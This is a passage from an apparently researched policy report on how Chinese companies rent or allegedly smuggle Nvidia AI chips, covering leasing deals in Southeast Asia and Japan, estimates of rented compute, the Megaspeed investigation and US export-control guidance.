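3. Indosat supplied the computing power to INF Tech.

Lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal, according to Tom's Hardware. The restrictions on Inspur did not extend to Aivres, an American company, and INF Tech never received the chips.

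Unlike the seller in the example, Aivres knew who the tenant would be, because it had found INF Tech as a customer before Indosat agreed to buy the racks. Better screening would not have stopped the sale, since Aivres had no legal reason to refuse it on account of a Chinese tenant. Companies could rent chips openly at that time, so any concealment was more likely to be for commercial or political reasons. If the same lease required a licence, the parties would have a reason to hide the tenant.

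**Tencent and Datasection, Japan, December 2025.** According to Benzinga (2025), Datasection, a Japanese company that had recently moved from marketing services into AI data centres, rented out computing power from Blackwell chips it owned at a site near Osaka. The Financial Times reported that Datasection had won more than $1.2 billion in contracts with one large customer for a significant portion of its 15,000 Blackwells. In a passage of that report quoted by Wccftech, people familiar with the matter identified the customer as Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, and said it dealt with Datasection through a third party.

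Later accounts are more definite than the original wording, which doesn't specify how many of the 15,000 chips Tencent could use or what the third party did. The Carnegie Endowment, for example, describes a $1.2 billion deal by Tencent itself for 15,000 chips.

Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, would not confirm the customer's name, replying "I don't say yes; I don't say no", according to Asianet Newsable. The outlet also quotes Nvidia's view that the export rules allow such clouds "by design". An incident database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the case as *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025), but the entry states that the arrangement did not violate the rules then in force. No source alleges that Datasection's chips left its data centres, so this too was rental.

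**ByteDance and Aolani Cloud, Malaysia, March 2026.** The largest of these deals was still a plan when the Wall Street Journal described it. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, together containing roughly 36,000 B200 chips. Reuters put the likely cost at more than $2.5 billion and wrote that ByteDance wanted the computing power for research outside China and for customers worldwide.

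Tom's Hardware reported that Aolani would formally own and operate the machines and that Aivres would again supply them. Nvidia considered the arrangement legal as long as the cluster complied with US export controls. An Aolani spokesperson told Reuters that the company adhered fully to its obligations.

The Standard reported that Aolani had told the Journal it was operating with about $100 million in hardware. The new cluster would have been worth 25 times as much, apparently for a single customer. That does not make ByteDance an owner, and the headquarters test depends on ownership. But a neocloud that gets most of its income from one tenant may have little freedom in how it runs its machines, so the tenant could have much of an owner's influence without holding any shares.

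In November 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). TechSpot reported that they leased the capacity from non-Chinese operators, an arrangement that a Singapore-based data-centre executive called "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers. Semafor mentions the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, while TechSpot describes chips related to the A100 and H100. This discrepancy affects any estimate of how much computing power the companies leased, because an H20 does only about 15 percent as many operations a second as an H100.

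Some Chinese companies rent chips located in the United States. TweakTown's *Loophole* recounts a report in The Information, a technology publication, that ByteDance was renting Nvidia chips there from Oracle and that China Telecom had made similar arrangements with other providers. No chips left the country, so there was no export to license. ByteDance also had an ordinary business reason to rent some of this capacity, since TikTok had a large American audience.

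### Suspected smuggling and the C4ADS trade records

In August 2026 BIS's enforcement branch began compiling two lists, one of countries with black markets that moved chips into China and another of countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc 2026). The second list was unusual for enforcement staff because remote access was not illegal.

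The review followed a senior White House official's accusation that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had illegally obtained Nvidia's best chips and had also used such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The first allegation describes diversion, but the second may describe a lawful lease, unless the party in Thailand had obtained the chips illegally.

A case in Singapore is harder to classify. In February 2025, prosecutors there charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. AFP reported that the servers had gone from the United States to Singapore and then to Malaysia, but Singapore's government did not know their final destination. Local media linked the case to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. If the servers stayed in a Malaysian data centre to be rented out, they did not reach China, but the fraud charges would not depend on whether they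 did.

C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data for diverted chips. In September 2026 it reported 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. They went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

Researchers trace goods through successive trade records. In earlier work with the New York Times, C4ADS had found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan that were marked as containing restricted chips. The company had also sent similar hardware onward. Such a match is good evidence of a route, but weaker evidence that the same machines made both journeys, unless the records include serial numbers.

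C4ADS also searched Chinese purchasing records from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. Sellers often hid the chips in large orders of other products, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). In a third part of the work, C4ADS examined Megaspeed's owners.

The sums are small. The 50 shipments totaled $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is about the price of one and a half of the baseboards that Hao Global bought. At the price the Chinese universities paid, about $30,000 per chip, $13.4 million would buy fewer than 450 chips. C4ADS wrote that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, because it counted only chips named in the available documents.

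Epoch AI's estimate is roughly a thousand times larger: smugglers had moved computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI started from criminal charges and press investigations, adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, and combined the result with a separate estimate of how many chips Chinese dealers were selling. The public allegations added up to almost 300,000 H100s, so more than half of the central estimate is smuggling that nobody has documented.

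Neither method can measure renting. Leasing moves no goods across a border, so it doesn't appear in the trade data. Epoch AI excluded cloud computing outside China, which it described as generally permitted, subject to restrictions on end use and checks against sanctions lists.

### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

Researchers express these estimates in H100-equivalents, which they calculate by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. A B200 counts as about 2.5. The measure leaves out memory and software, so it is only a rough guide to how useful a chip is.

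The most detailed estimate is in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published in spring 2026. It estimates that Chinese companies could remotely use computing power equivalent to about 1.03 million H100s, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Aqib Zakaria, who wrote it, listed known clusters and gave each a plausible range. The range was narrow where journalists had confirmed a chip count, as with INF Tech, and wide for the largest item, a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor involving ByteDance and Oracle. He added ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and other reports, and a multiplier for undiscovered leases. The estimate is the median total from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picked random values from all these ranges and added them up.

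Much of the result depends on judgement. INF Tech's chips are equivalent to about 5,800 H100s, Datasection's 15,000 chips to about 37,500, and Aolani's planned cluster to about 90,000. Even if Tencent used all of Datasection's chips and Aolani completed its cluster, the three together would make up roughly 13 percent of the median. The rest comes from less well-documented clusters and from the multiplier, for which by definition there is no direct evidence.

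King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set a lower and an upper bound instead. The lower bound, 670,000 H100-equivalents, is the total that press reports and company statements support. For the upper bound, Cassia King started with all the American-designed AI chips sold since 2022 and removed those that Chinese companies could not be renting:

- About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025.
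- About 16 million remained after she subtracted sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services.
- About 11 million remained after she subtracted the chips that leading American AI companies were using.
- About 9 million remained after she sorted through the smaller buyers.

The 9 million figure is an upper limit, because Chinese companies would reach it only if they rented every chip on the market. King thought the true number was probably near 670,000 if the press reports were accurate. That seems a little low, since reporters are unlikely to have found every lease. The two estimates draw on many of the same news reports, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

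ChinaTalk had a better check on its estimate of the total computing power available to China, which was 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A second writer instead estimated how much computing power Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and did not see the first result until he had finished. He also arrived at 2.8 million, though he said in the second ChinaTalk article that his estimate involved a good deal of guesswork and that both figures could be wrong. The check does not show how much of the total is rented.

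If ChinaTalk's median is right, renting supplied more than a third of the total and was the largest source, ahead of chips made in China (about 904,000), legal imports (460,000) and smuggling (452,000). On that estimate, renting increased the computing power available to Chinese companies by about 56 percent. King calculates that a million rented H100-equivalents would add at least 80 percent, which implies a lower count of the chips that China has at home. Renting probably supplied more than smuggling, but the ranges overlap so much that the reverse could be true. The two categories can also be hard to separate. Epoch AI's smuggling allegations include about 50,000 chips linked to Megaspeed, and any of those running in data centres outside China should be counted as rented instead.

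Zakaria doubted that Chinese companies could use this rented capacity for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delays. That objection seems weak for a single large cluster, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another, which they can do quickly inside one building wherever the customer is. Alibaba and ByteDance were also reportedly already training models in Southeast Asia. Distance would matter more if a company tried to combine small leases in several countries into one training run.

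Most of the rented chips are outside the United States. The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, estimated in December 2026 that American data centres provided about 13 percent of China's remote access to AI chips, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*. The group attributed most of that share to ByteDance, which it expected to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips (range 10,000 to 200,000) from American providers by the end of the year.

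The providers could narrow such ranges considerably because they know how many chips they rent to each account. Zakaria asked all four major American cloud companies what percentage of their computing power served companies headquartered in China, and none would tell him.

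## 2015 to December 2026: Megaspeed and the search for its owners

Megaspeed International, a Singapore neocloud, became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia within about two years of entering the business. It agreed to supply computing power to a subsidiary of Alibaba, a kind of rental that US export law mostly did not restrict at the time. US prosecutors allege that it also helped smuggle chips into China, which the law prohibited. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. As of 8 December 2026, prosecutors had charged people who allegedly worked with Megaspeed, but not the company.

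### The owners on the register

Megaspeed began as 7Road International, the overseas arm of a Chinese video-game developer, and registered in Singapore in September 2015. According to ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026), an Associated Press report, it took its present name in March 2023, when all its shares passed to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who became Megaspeed's managing director that month.

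She held the post until November 2023. That month Swiftdata, a newly formed Singapore company, became the sole owner. Swiftdata belongs to Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean businessman also known as James Tan. He is the only registered director of each company, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026).

The headquarters test took effect on 17 November 2023. If the Chinese game developer had still owned Megaspeed on that day, nobody could have sold it H100s without a licence. Under Huang Le Limited, the need for a licence would have depended on where that company had its headquarters, which its British Virgin Islands registration doesn't settle. Under Swiftdata, the ownership chain was Singaporean on paper, so the test did not apply. The last transfer looks well timed because BIS had issued the test a month before it took effect, but owners sell companies for many reasons, and the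 timing alone is weak evidence of a motive.

Liang describes Tan's whereabouts as unclear. Reporters could not get into Megaspeed's registered office, and they found an interior design firm at the address Swiftdata had registered in April 2026. Small companies often register at addresses where they have no staff, but Swiftdata owned a company with almost $3 billion in assets. In a statement on 12 November 2026, Megaspeed gave Tan's title as chairman and chief executive.

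### Who was in charge

Megaspeed told the Associated Press that Alice Huang left on 30 August 2025 and has no role there now. She had stopped being a director 21 months earlier, so she must have held some other position in between, one the register does not show. The Straits Times asked Megaspeed what that position was and got no answer.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that US agents interviewed "CEO Alice Huang" in June 2025. Singapore's government described her as the chief executive and chairperson at that time, and one of the company's key controllers. Singapore's police suspected that she had given them inaccurate information to play down her role. Koh (2026) reports in *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* that the government has since barred her from returning.

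In December 2026, US prosecutors made a similar claim without naming her. They alleged that a person they call "Owner-1" had "maintained a leadership role" after stepping down as managing director in November 2023. *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Owner-1's career matches Alice Huang's. Prosecutors have not charged her, and the indictment does not accuse her of wrongdoing.

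The earliest of these public claims came in May 2026 from Culper Research, a short seller, which quoted a Megaspeed employee as saying that Alice Huang was "actually still our boss". Culper had bet against Nvidia's shares and stood to profit if damaging claims about Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, lowered their price. Its bias matters less on this point than on others, because officials without that financial interest later reached much the same view.

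The evidence that she ran Megaspeed after November 2023 is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that she owned it is weaker. The prosecutors' label "Owner-1" suggests what they believe, but it doesn't show who held the shares, or for whom. C4ADS, which traced the company's ownership from corporate records, concluded only that its ultimate beneficial owners "may have ties" to China.

The difference would not have mattered under the customer-identification rule that Commerce proposed in 2024, because anyone with substantial control would have counted as a beneficial owner. Secret ownership by Alice Huang also would not have triggered the headquarters test, which does not depend on the nationality of individual owners.

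### Five sums of money

The other puzzle is how a former game company's subsidiary paid for so many chips. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) carries a Reuters report on Megaspeed's internal records, which add some large figures to those already public. (The headline is in Singapore dollars.) The sums measure different things:

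| Amount in US dollars | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About $33 million | Total assets at the end of 2023, worked back from the growth rate | ABC News |
| Almost $3 billion | Total assets at the end of 2024, roughly 90 times as much | ABC News |
| At least $4.6 billion | Nvidia hardware imported by Megaspeed and its affiliates up to November 2025 | Liang, citing Bloomberg |
| $13.3 billion | Deals in 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 | AsiaOne |
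| About $4.2 billion | Advance payments by an Alibaba subsidiary to Megaspeed and other companies | AsiaOne |

The largest figure is the least useful for estimating how many chips Megaspeed had. It combines equipment orders with customer deposits, data-centre agreements and loans, so the same servers could be counted when a customer pays a deposit, again when a lender advances money and again when Megaspeed places the order. It also includes about $300 million of agreements between Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian companies, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

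A company with $33 million could not have bought billions of dollars' worth of servers with its own money, so someone else must have provided most of the funding. Fast growth on borrowed money is normal for a neocloud and does not by itself suggest smuggling. But it means the source of the money is a better guide than the share register to who was behind the business.

### 136,000 chips and the site visits

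The $4.6 billion of imports amounted to about 136,000 chips, or roughly $34,000 each. That is close to the $30,000 that Chinese universities paid in the purchases C4ADS found, so the import value and the chip count are at least consistent. The chip count is nearly three times the 50,000 H100s that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allotted to most countries for three years.

Nvidia visited Megaspeed's sites to check whether the hardware was there. If Nvidia counted fewer chips than Megaspeed had imported, some may have gone to China, but there are also innocent explanations. Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026), so some chips may have been at sites nobody visited. Others may have been stored in crates until a building with enough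 power was available. A server can also appear twice in import records if it enters one country and then moves to another.

The size of the fleet makes a full count difficult, and an inspector at one site would see only part of it. If all 136,000 chips were H100s in eight-chip servers, they would fill 17,000 servers. The chips alone would draw up to 95 megawatts, more than a hundred times as much as the chips in the hypothetical 1,200-chip neocloud.

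An inspection that found every server apparently in place would not prove that the real ones were still there. In the related smuggling case, the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers to show inspectors after the real ones had gone to China. A stronger test would compare the serial numbers on working machines with the sellers' records, then repeat the check at short notice some weeks later.

Megaspeed announced in November 2026 that a US law firm would take a full inventory of its chips and independently verify its compliance with export controls. If the inventory includes serial numbers and Nvidia can check them, it could resolve much of the uncertainty. It could not show where any missing chips went, but investigators could use it to identify which ones to look for.

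### The rentals to Alibaba

Some of Megaspeed's largest recorded deals were with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company founded in July 2023 and owned by Alibaba. By the time of these deals, Apex would have needed a licence to buy H100s because its parent was in China, but it generally would not have needed one to rent them.

The records that Reuters reviewed include a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both amended an existing agreement to supply computing power from data centres outside China. Other entries cover projects in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, and some of the capacity agreements with Apex run through 2028.

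Reuters did not publish the number of chips per system, but both entries come to about $3.45 million per system. The racks that Indosat bought to serve INF Tech cost about $3.1 million each and held 72 chips, so Megaspeed's systems were probably similar racks. If they also held 72 chips each, the two entries together cover about 76,000 chips, or more than half of the 136,000. The true figure could be much lower, since two amendments to one agreement may overlap and Megaspeed may not have received everything in its contracts.

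The deposit also seems to have been close to the full price of the hardware, so the tenant appears to have put up much of the money that an operator and its lenders normally provide.

Apex had further protection under an agreement of 18 June 2024, in which Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix pledged IT and network equipment and other assets to it, according to corporate records that Cheong and Liang describe. Apex could claim these assets if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations, and the pledge was still active on 11 November 2026. If the equipment included AI servers, Apex, a Chinese-owned company, had a claim on machines that sellers would have needed a licence to ship to it.

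Culper's May 2026 report went further, alleging that Alibaba might have channelled billions of dollars through Apex to finance Megaspeed's purchases. The deposits and the pledge make this more plausible, but the records of them show only what the parties agreed, not how Megaspeed spent the money. Culper's financial interest is a stronger reason for caution here, because the amount matters and Culper gained from a high figure.

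It is unclear whether Apex was a tenant or, in effect, the buyer, and no court or agency has publicly decided. Under the 2009 opinion, a tenant needed no licence. But Reuters mentions US rules from 2023 that aimed to curb shipments of restricted chips acquired on behalf of Chinese companies. A customer that advances the price of the servers, has a claim on equipment and reserves the output for years starts to look like an owner, even if it never takes delivery.

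Reuters could not tell from the records who ultimately used the computing power or whether Chinese firms accessed it remotely, and found no evidence in them that hardware went to China. According to *Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026), the New York Times did trace chips that Megaspeed ran for Alibaba, and linked Alibaba to China's military through a laboratory that Alibaba had co-founded. Alibaba called the claims groundless and says that Apex never diverted chips in breach of US restrictions.

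Megaspeed bought some of its hardware from Aivres, the Inspur-linked manufacturer in the INF Tech deal. Nvidia told Reuters that it was still vetting Aivres and had no plans to supply it, according to AsiaOne.

### What the checks found in 2024 and 2025

The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after detecting suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Indirect sales mattered because Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through server manufacturers, so it might not have had complete records itself.

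Nvidia reported no diversion, but it put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, later said that Megaspeed had refused to open some boxes, according to a Fortune headline linked in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). A company that cannot look inside a box cannot tell whether the chips are there, so Nvidia could consistently report no diversion and still stop sales. Stopping sales was sensible, but "no evidence of diversion" is a much weaker assurance when the customer has restricted the search.

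The no-sell list applied to Nvidia's own business and placed no legal duty on server manufacturers or brokers that already had chips in stock. It also did little to warn the public. When Liang wrote in November 2026, Megaspeed's website still described the company as an Nvidia Cloud Partner.

Also in June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The US departments' statement does not include a chip count or the result of the check. The check presumably took place in Singapore, because Singaporean officials took part, but much of the capacity in Megaspeed's contracts was in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. It may therefore have been a better test of what the company said about itself than of where the chips were. Afterwards the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says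 it cooperated with BIS's inspections.

Singapore had started its own inquiry four months earlier. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the police and customs service opened it in February 2025 without a request from any other country, and it covered several companies and their officers. The suspected offences were false declarations about server purchases and related matters. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its police needed evidence that somebody had lied. A buyer who sent chips to China but was truthful about it would not have committed that offence.

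The police questioned Alice Huang and withheld her passport, but found insufficient evidence that she had made false declarations. They said they had received limited information. Singapore asked in 2025 for information about the server manufacturer Supermicro but had received little help by November 2026, according to Koh. The police therefore made their finding on an incomplete record, and it is unclear whether better evidence exists. Inquiries into Megaspeed and six other people were still open.

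American prosecutors were investigating sales of Supermicro servers at the time, while Singapore was investigating what buyers had told suppliers about servers. Frustratingly, each government probably held records that would have helped the other. Prosecutors can have good reasons to withhold evidence during a criminal inquiry, such as protecting a witness, but here it meant that Singapore decided about one suspect without material it had asked for.

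### The blacklist of November 2026

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. The six were its parent Swiftdata, four subsidiaries in Malaysia, Thailand and apparently Indonesia, and Apex. Accounts differ on where one subsidiary, PT Megaspeed International, is located, but "PT" is the usual abbreviation for an Indonesian company, and Malaysia's government counted only two of the seven companies as Malaysian.

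The licence requirement covers everything subject to US export controls, including spare parts. BIS based its decision on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). It did not find that diversion had occurred. This standard is deliberately lower than a criminal court's, since the list exists partly to stop shipments before anyone can prove a crime.

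The same low standard makes the delay harder to explain. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four departments had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months but "commerce has the pen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican from Nebraska, demanded an explanation from Commerce. Investigators might have caused part of the delay by trying not to alarm a suspect while they gathered evidence, but agents had interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive in person by June 2025.

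Within a day, Malaysia's trade ministry said the country's investment agency would advise every data-centre operator not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*). The Entity List mainly restricts the supply of goods, software and technology, so Malaysia's advice covered more of the rental business than the American measure that prompted it.

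Hosts can act on less evidence than governments need, and one of Megaspeed's hosts ended its lease. But a host that evicts a tenant can no longer check on the servers. Unless someone records where the tenant takes them, the eviction makes it harder to find out whether any went to China.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country did not want companies to use it to get around American controls, and that its investigations were continuing. Alibaba said it would pursue all legal avenues against the listing of Apex.

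### Jensen Huang's testimony and the Supermicro case

In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned for 11 days after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), whom some US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

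He also said that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". That fairly describes the chains in this business, but it is less convincing for Megaspeed, which called itself an Nvidia partner and was one of Nvidia's larger customers. It could still apply to whoever bought from Megaspeed or used it as a cover. He told lawmakers that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed, and promised to "get to the bottom" of what officials and journalists had reported.

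Five days later, prosecutors in New York unsealed charges that contradicted Megaspeed's account of its business much more directly. They had begun the case in March 2026, when the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced an indictment of three men over servers worth billions of dollars:

- Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial.
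- Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a Supermicro employee and Taiwanese citizen, is a fugitive.
- Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker, pleaded guilty in October 2026.

Supermicro says that the alleged conduct violated its policies and that it is cooperating with the government. Prosecutors valued the servers in that case at about $2.5 billion.

The new indictment replaced the earlier one and added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, the chief executive and owner of a Chinese electronics company. According to Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026), he faces three conspiracy charges with a combined maximum of 30 years in prison. Officials believe he is in China. In the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), prosecutors link the scheme to Megaspeed by name for the first time.

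Prosecutors allege that Shao put up money for servers with Nvidia chips and used companies he controlled to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. They say that in April 2025 Liaw told a broker to have a Japanese front company buy more than 1,000 servers, some with Blackwell chips, and ship them to Megaspeed. Liaw also allegedly pressed members of Supermicro's compliance team to finish their review faster when they questioned suspicious purchases. Prosecutors say the defendants set up dummy servers for an inspection, in some cases after the real ones had already gone to China.

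In April 2025 Nvidia had not yet put Megaspeed on its no-sell list, so the front company cannot have been a way around that list. If the allegation is true, the company more likely hid how much Megaspeed was buying, or for whom. The alleged dealings continued in July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, when Liaw allegedly sent Shao a message urging him to order 256 servers quickly.

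According to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026), an Associated Press report, the indictment describes Megaspeed as a business that "purports to provide legitimate cloud computing services" while helping to divert Nvidia technology to China. Prosecutors also allege that some customers had ties to the Chinese military and that Shao owns a company that makes components for missile and radar systems.

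If they can prove this, Megaspeed's rental business would have been both real and useful as a cover. A property company that orders a thousand AI servers attracts attention, as a front company in Tampa might have done, but a neocloud has an obvious reason to order them. It can also truthfully say it has Chinese customers. A seller who hears that may assume the servers will stay in Malaysia and the customers will use them over a network, which was usually lawful, and not ask whether some of the servers will be sent to the customers.

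These are still allegations. Sun's guilty plea is stronger evidence of a smuggling scheme than the indictment alone, but he entered it before prosecutors made their claims about Megaspeed public. One broker's plea also does not establish what Megaspeed's managers knew. Megaspeed has said that it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and that media claims about it lack verifiable evidence. The Justice Department says it has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law.

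### Which disclosure would have changed the outcome

Even if Megaspeed had truthfully told every seller in November 2023 who its beneficial owner was, the headquarters test might not have made them apply for a licence. If the owner was Tan, the statement would have matched the register. If it was Alice Huang, the sellers would have had a reason to be careful, but the test would have required a licence only if Megaspeed had a parent company headquartered in China. Prosecutors say Shao's electronics company was affiliated with Megaspeed, but an affiliate need not be a parent.

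A truthful customer list in June 2024 would not have stopped the rentals to Apex either, because they were generally lawful until BIS issued its remote access rule in November 2026. But American officials would have learned from it, more than two years before the rule, that an Alibaba subsidiary had a financial claim on a neocloud's equipment in Malaysia. They might have regulated such deals earlier, or at least asked whether Apex was only a tenant. The pledge was in Malaysian corporate records, so anyone who knew which company to look up could have found some of this information.

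A public warning in June 2025 would probably have had more effect on the alleged smuggling. Every server manufacturer and host could have learned that month of Nvidia's decision to stop selling, through an Entity List addition or a simpler notice. The warning would have come too late for the April order, and it would have worked only against purchases in Megaspeed's name, whereas the defendants allegedly used other companies' names.

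If the prosecutors are right, the most useful disclosure would have been who funded the April 2025 order, backed by bank records and made before Supermicro released the servers. That could have led to Shao and his Chinese company, and the sale would then have needed a licence that BIS would almost certainly have refused. If asked only to name its customer, the Japanese company would probably have given another false answer. Supermicro's compliance staff were already suspicious of some purchases, so they had a reason to ask about the funding.

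Shao could have passed the money through one more company first, but that company would have needed to explain its source. At the price Hao Global paid, the chips for a thousand eight-chip servers would have cost about $180 million.

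## May 2025 to May 2026: warnings, ownership tests and their suspension

On 13 May 2025, BIS published advice on how to recognise a suspicious buyer of AI chips. A few weeks earlier, more than 1,000 servers had allegedly been ordered for Megaspeed through a Japanese front company. BIS also announced in May that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and it did not restrict renting by regulation until November 2026. Until then, it relied mostly on older law and explained how that law applied to AI training. It also added an ownership test that lasted six weeks, and in May 2026 it had to confirm that its headquarters test was still in force.

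### When AI training can require a licence

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) drew on "catch-all" controls, which can require a licence because of what someone will do with the goods. BIS listed three activities that these controls might cover:

- exporting advanced chips to a company, such as a foreign cloud provider, that will use them to train AI models for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau
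- transferring chips within a country to someone who will use them for such training
- as a US person, providing support or a service that may assist such training

None of these requires a licence unless there is "knowledge" that the AI model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A seller therefore has to be aware of both who the training is for and what the finished model is for. The model's purpose is much harder to establish, because the model doesn't exist when the servers ship, and one that can sort intercepted messages for an intelligence service can also sort complaints for an airline. A seller who knew that a Malaysian neocloud would train a shopping assistant for Alibaba did not need a licence under these controls.

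As elsewhere in export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. BIS added that companies may not "self-blind" to avoid licence requirements. For example, a seller who hears that a tenant works for a Chinese intelligence agency cannot make the sale lawful by not asking what the AI model is for.

The second activity is the most relevant to rental companies, because a new end user or end use counts as a transfer and BIS applied this to chips that cloud providers already had. A neocloud could therefore need a licence long after its servers arrived. But the 2009 opinion had treated renting out a computer as a service in which the provider ships nothing. BIS did not explain whether a new tenant now counted as a new "end user" of the chips or only as a customer of the company that used them.

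The rule on US persons already covered missile, chemical and biological weapons work in 2009. BIS was now applying the same idea to AI training, so an American engineer at a foreign neocloud could need a licence to do their job if they knew what the model was for.

BIS also warned foreign companies that it could add them to the Entity List for training models that "could support" such uses, even if they had broken no rule. For a neocloud this may have been the more serious threat, because a listing does not depend on what the company knew and makes it hard to get new chips or even spare parts.

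### Eleven red flags

A red flag is a fact that should make a seller ask more questions before shipping. If the seller ignores it, officials may later infer that the seller knew about a violation. BIS listed 11 red flags for advanced chips, which come down to these:

- The customer bought no advanced chips before October 2022, or bought far more afterwards.
- Its address is a private home, a law office or a virtual office, or is close to that of a company on a US restricted-party list.
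- It has almost no presence online, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language.
- The company receiving the goods is in a business, such as freight forwarding, that has no use for large numbers of AI chips.
- The purchaser's address is in a country where the chips already need a licence.
- The seller can't find out where the chips will go, or where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.
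- The data centre can't confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space for the servers.
- A cloud provider can't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

The last flag applies whether the provider refuses to answer or doesn't know, which makes it unusually useful against a chain of leases. In the example chain, the Singapore neocloud cannot give the confirmation because only the broker knows the tenants. If the seller also can't find out whether the British Virgin Islands company has a parent in China, that is a second red flag. A seller who followed the guidance would have had to stop and ask about both.

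BIS did not specify what answer would be sufficient. If the neocloud had named the tenants and their Chinese owner, the seller would have resolved the uncertainty about the users. The sale could still have gone ahead without a licence, as long as the neocloud had no Chinese parent and the seller did not know of a weapons or intelligence purpose.

Megaspeed would probably have raised at least two of the flags, because it had grown from a game company's subsidiary into a large chip buyer after 2022 and had an Alibaba company as a customer. But the first flag is weak evidence by itself, because the market for renting AI chips grew enormously after 2022 and nearly every honest start-up in it would raise the same flag.

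### Checks on data centres and cloud providers

BIS recommended seven checks, especially for new customers and cloud providers. Sellers should look up when the customer was incorporated, trace its ownership to see whether it has a parent in a D:5 country or Macau, and ask whether the order fits its business. They should warn customers that the chips are subject to US export controls and get a signed statement naming the end user and the intended use.

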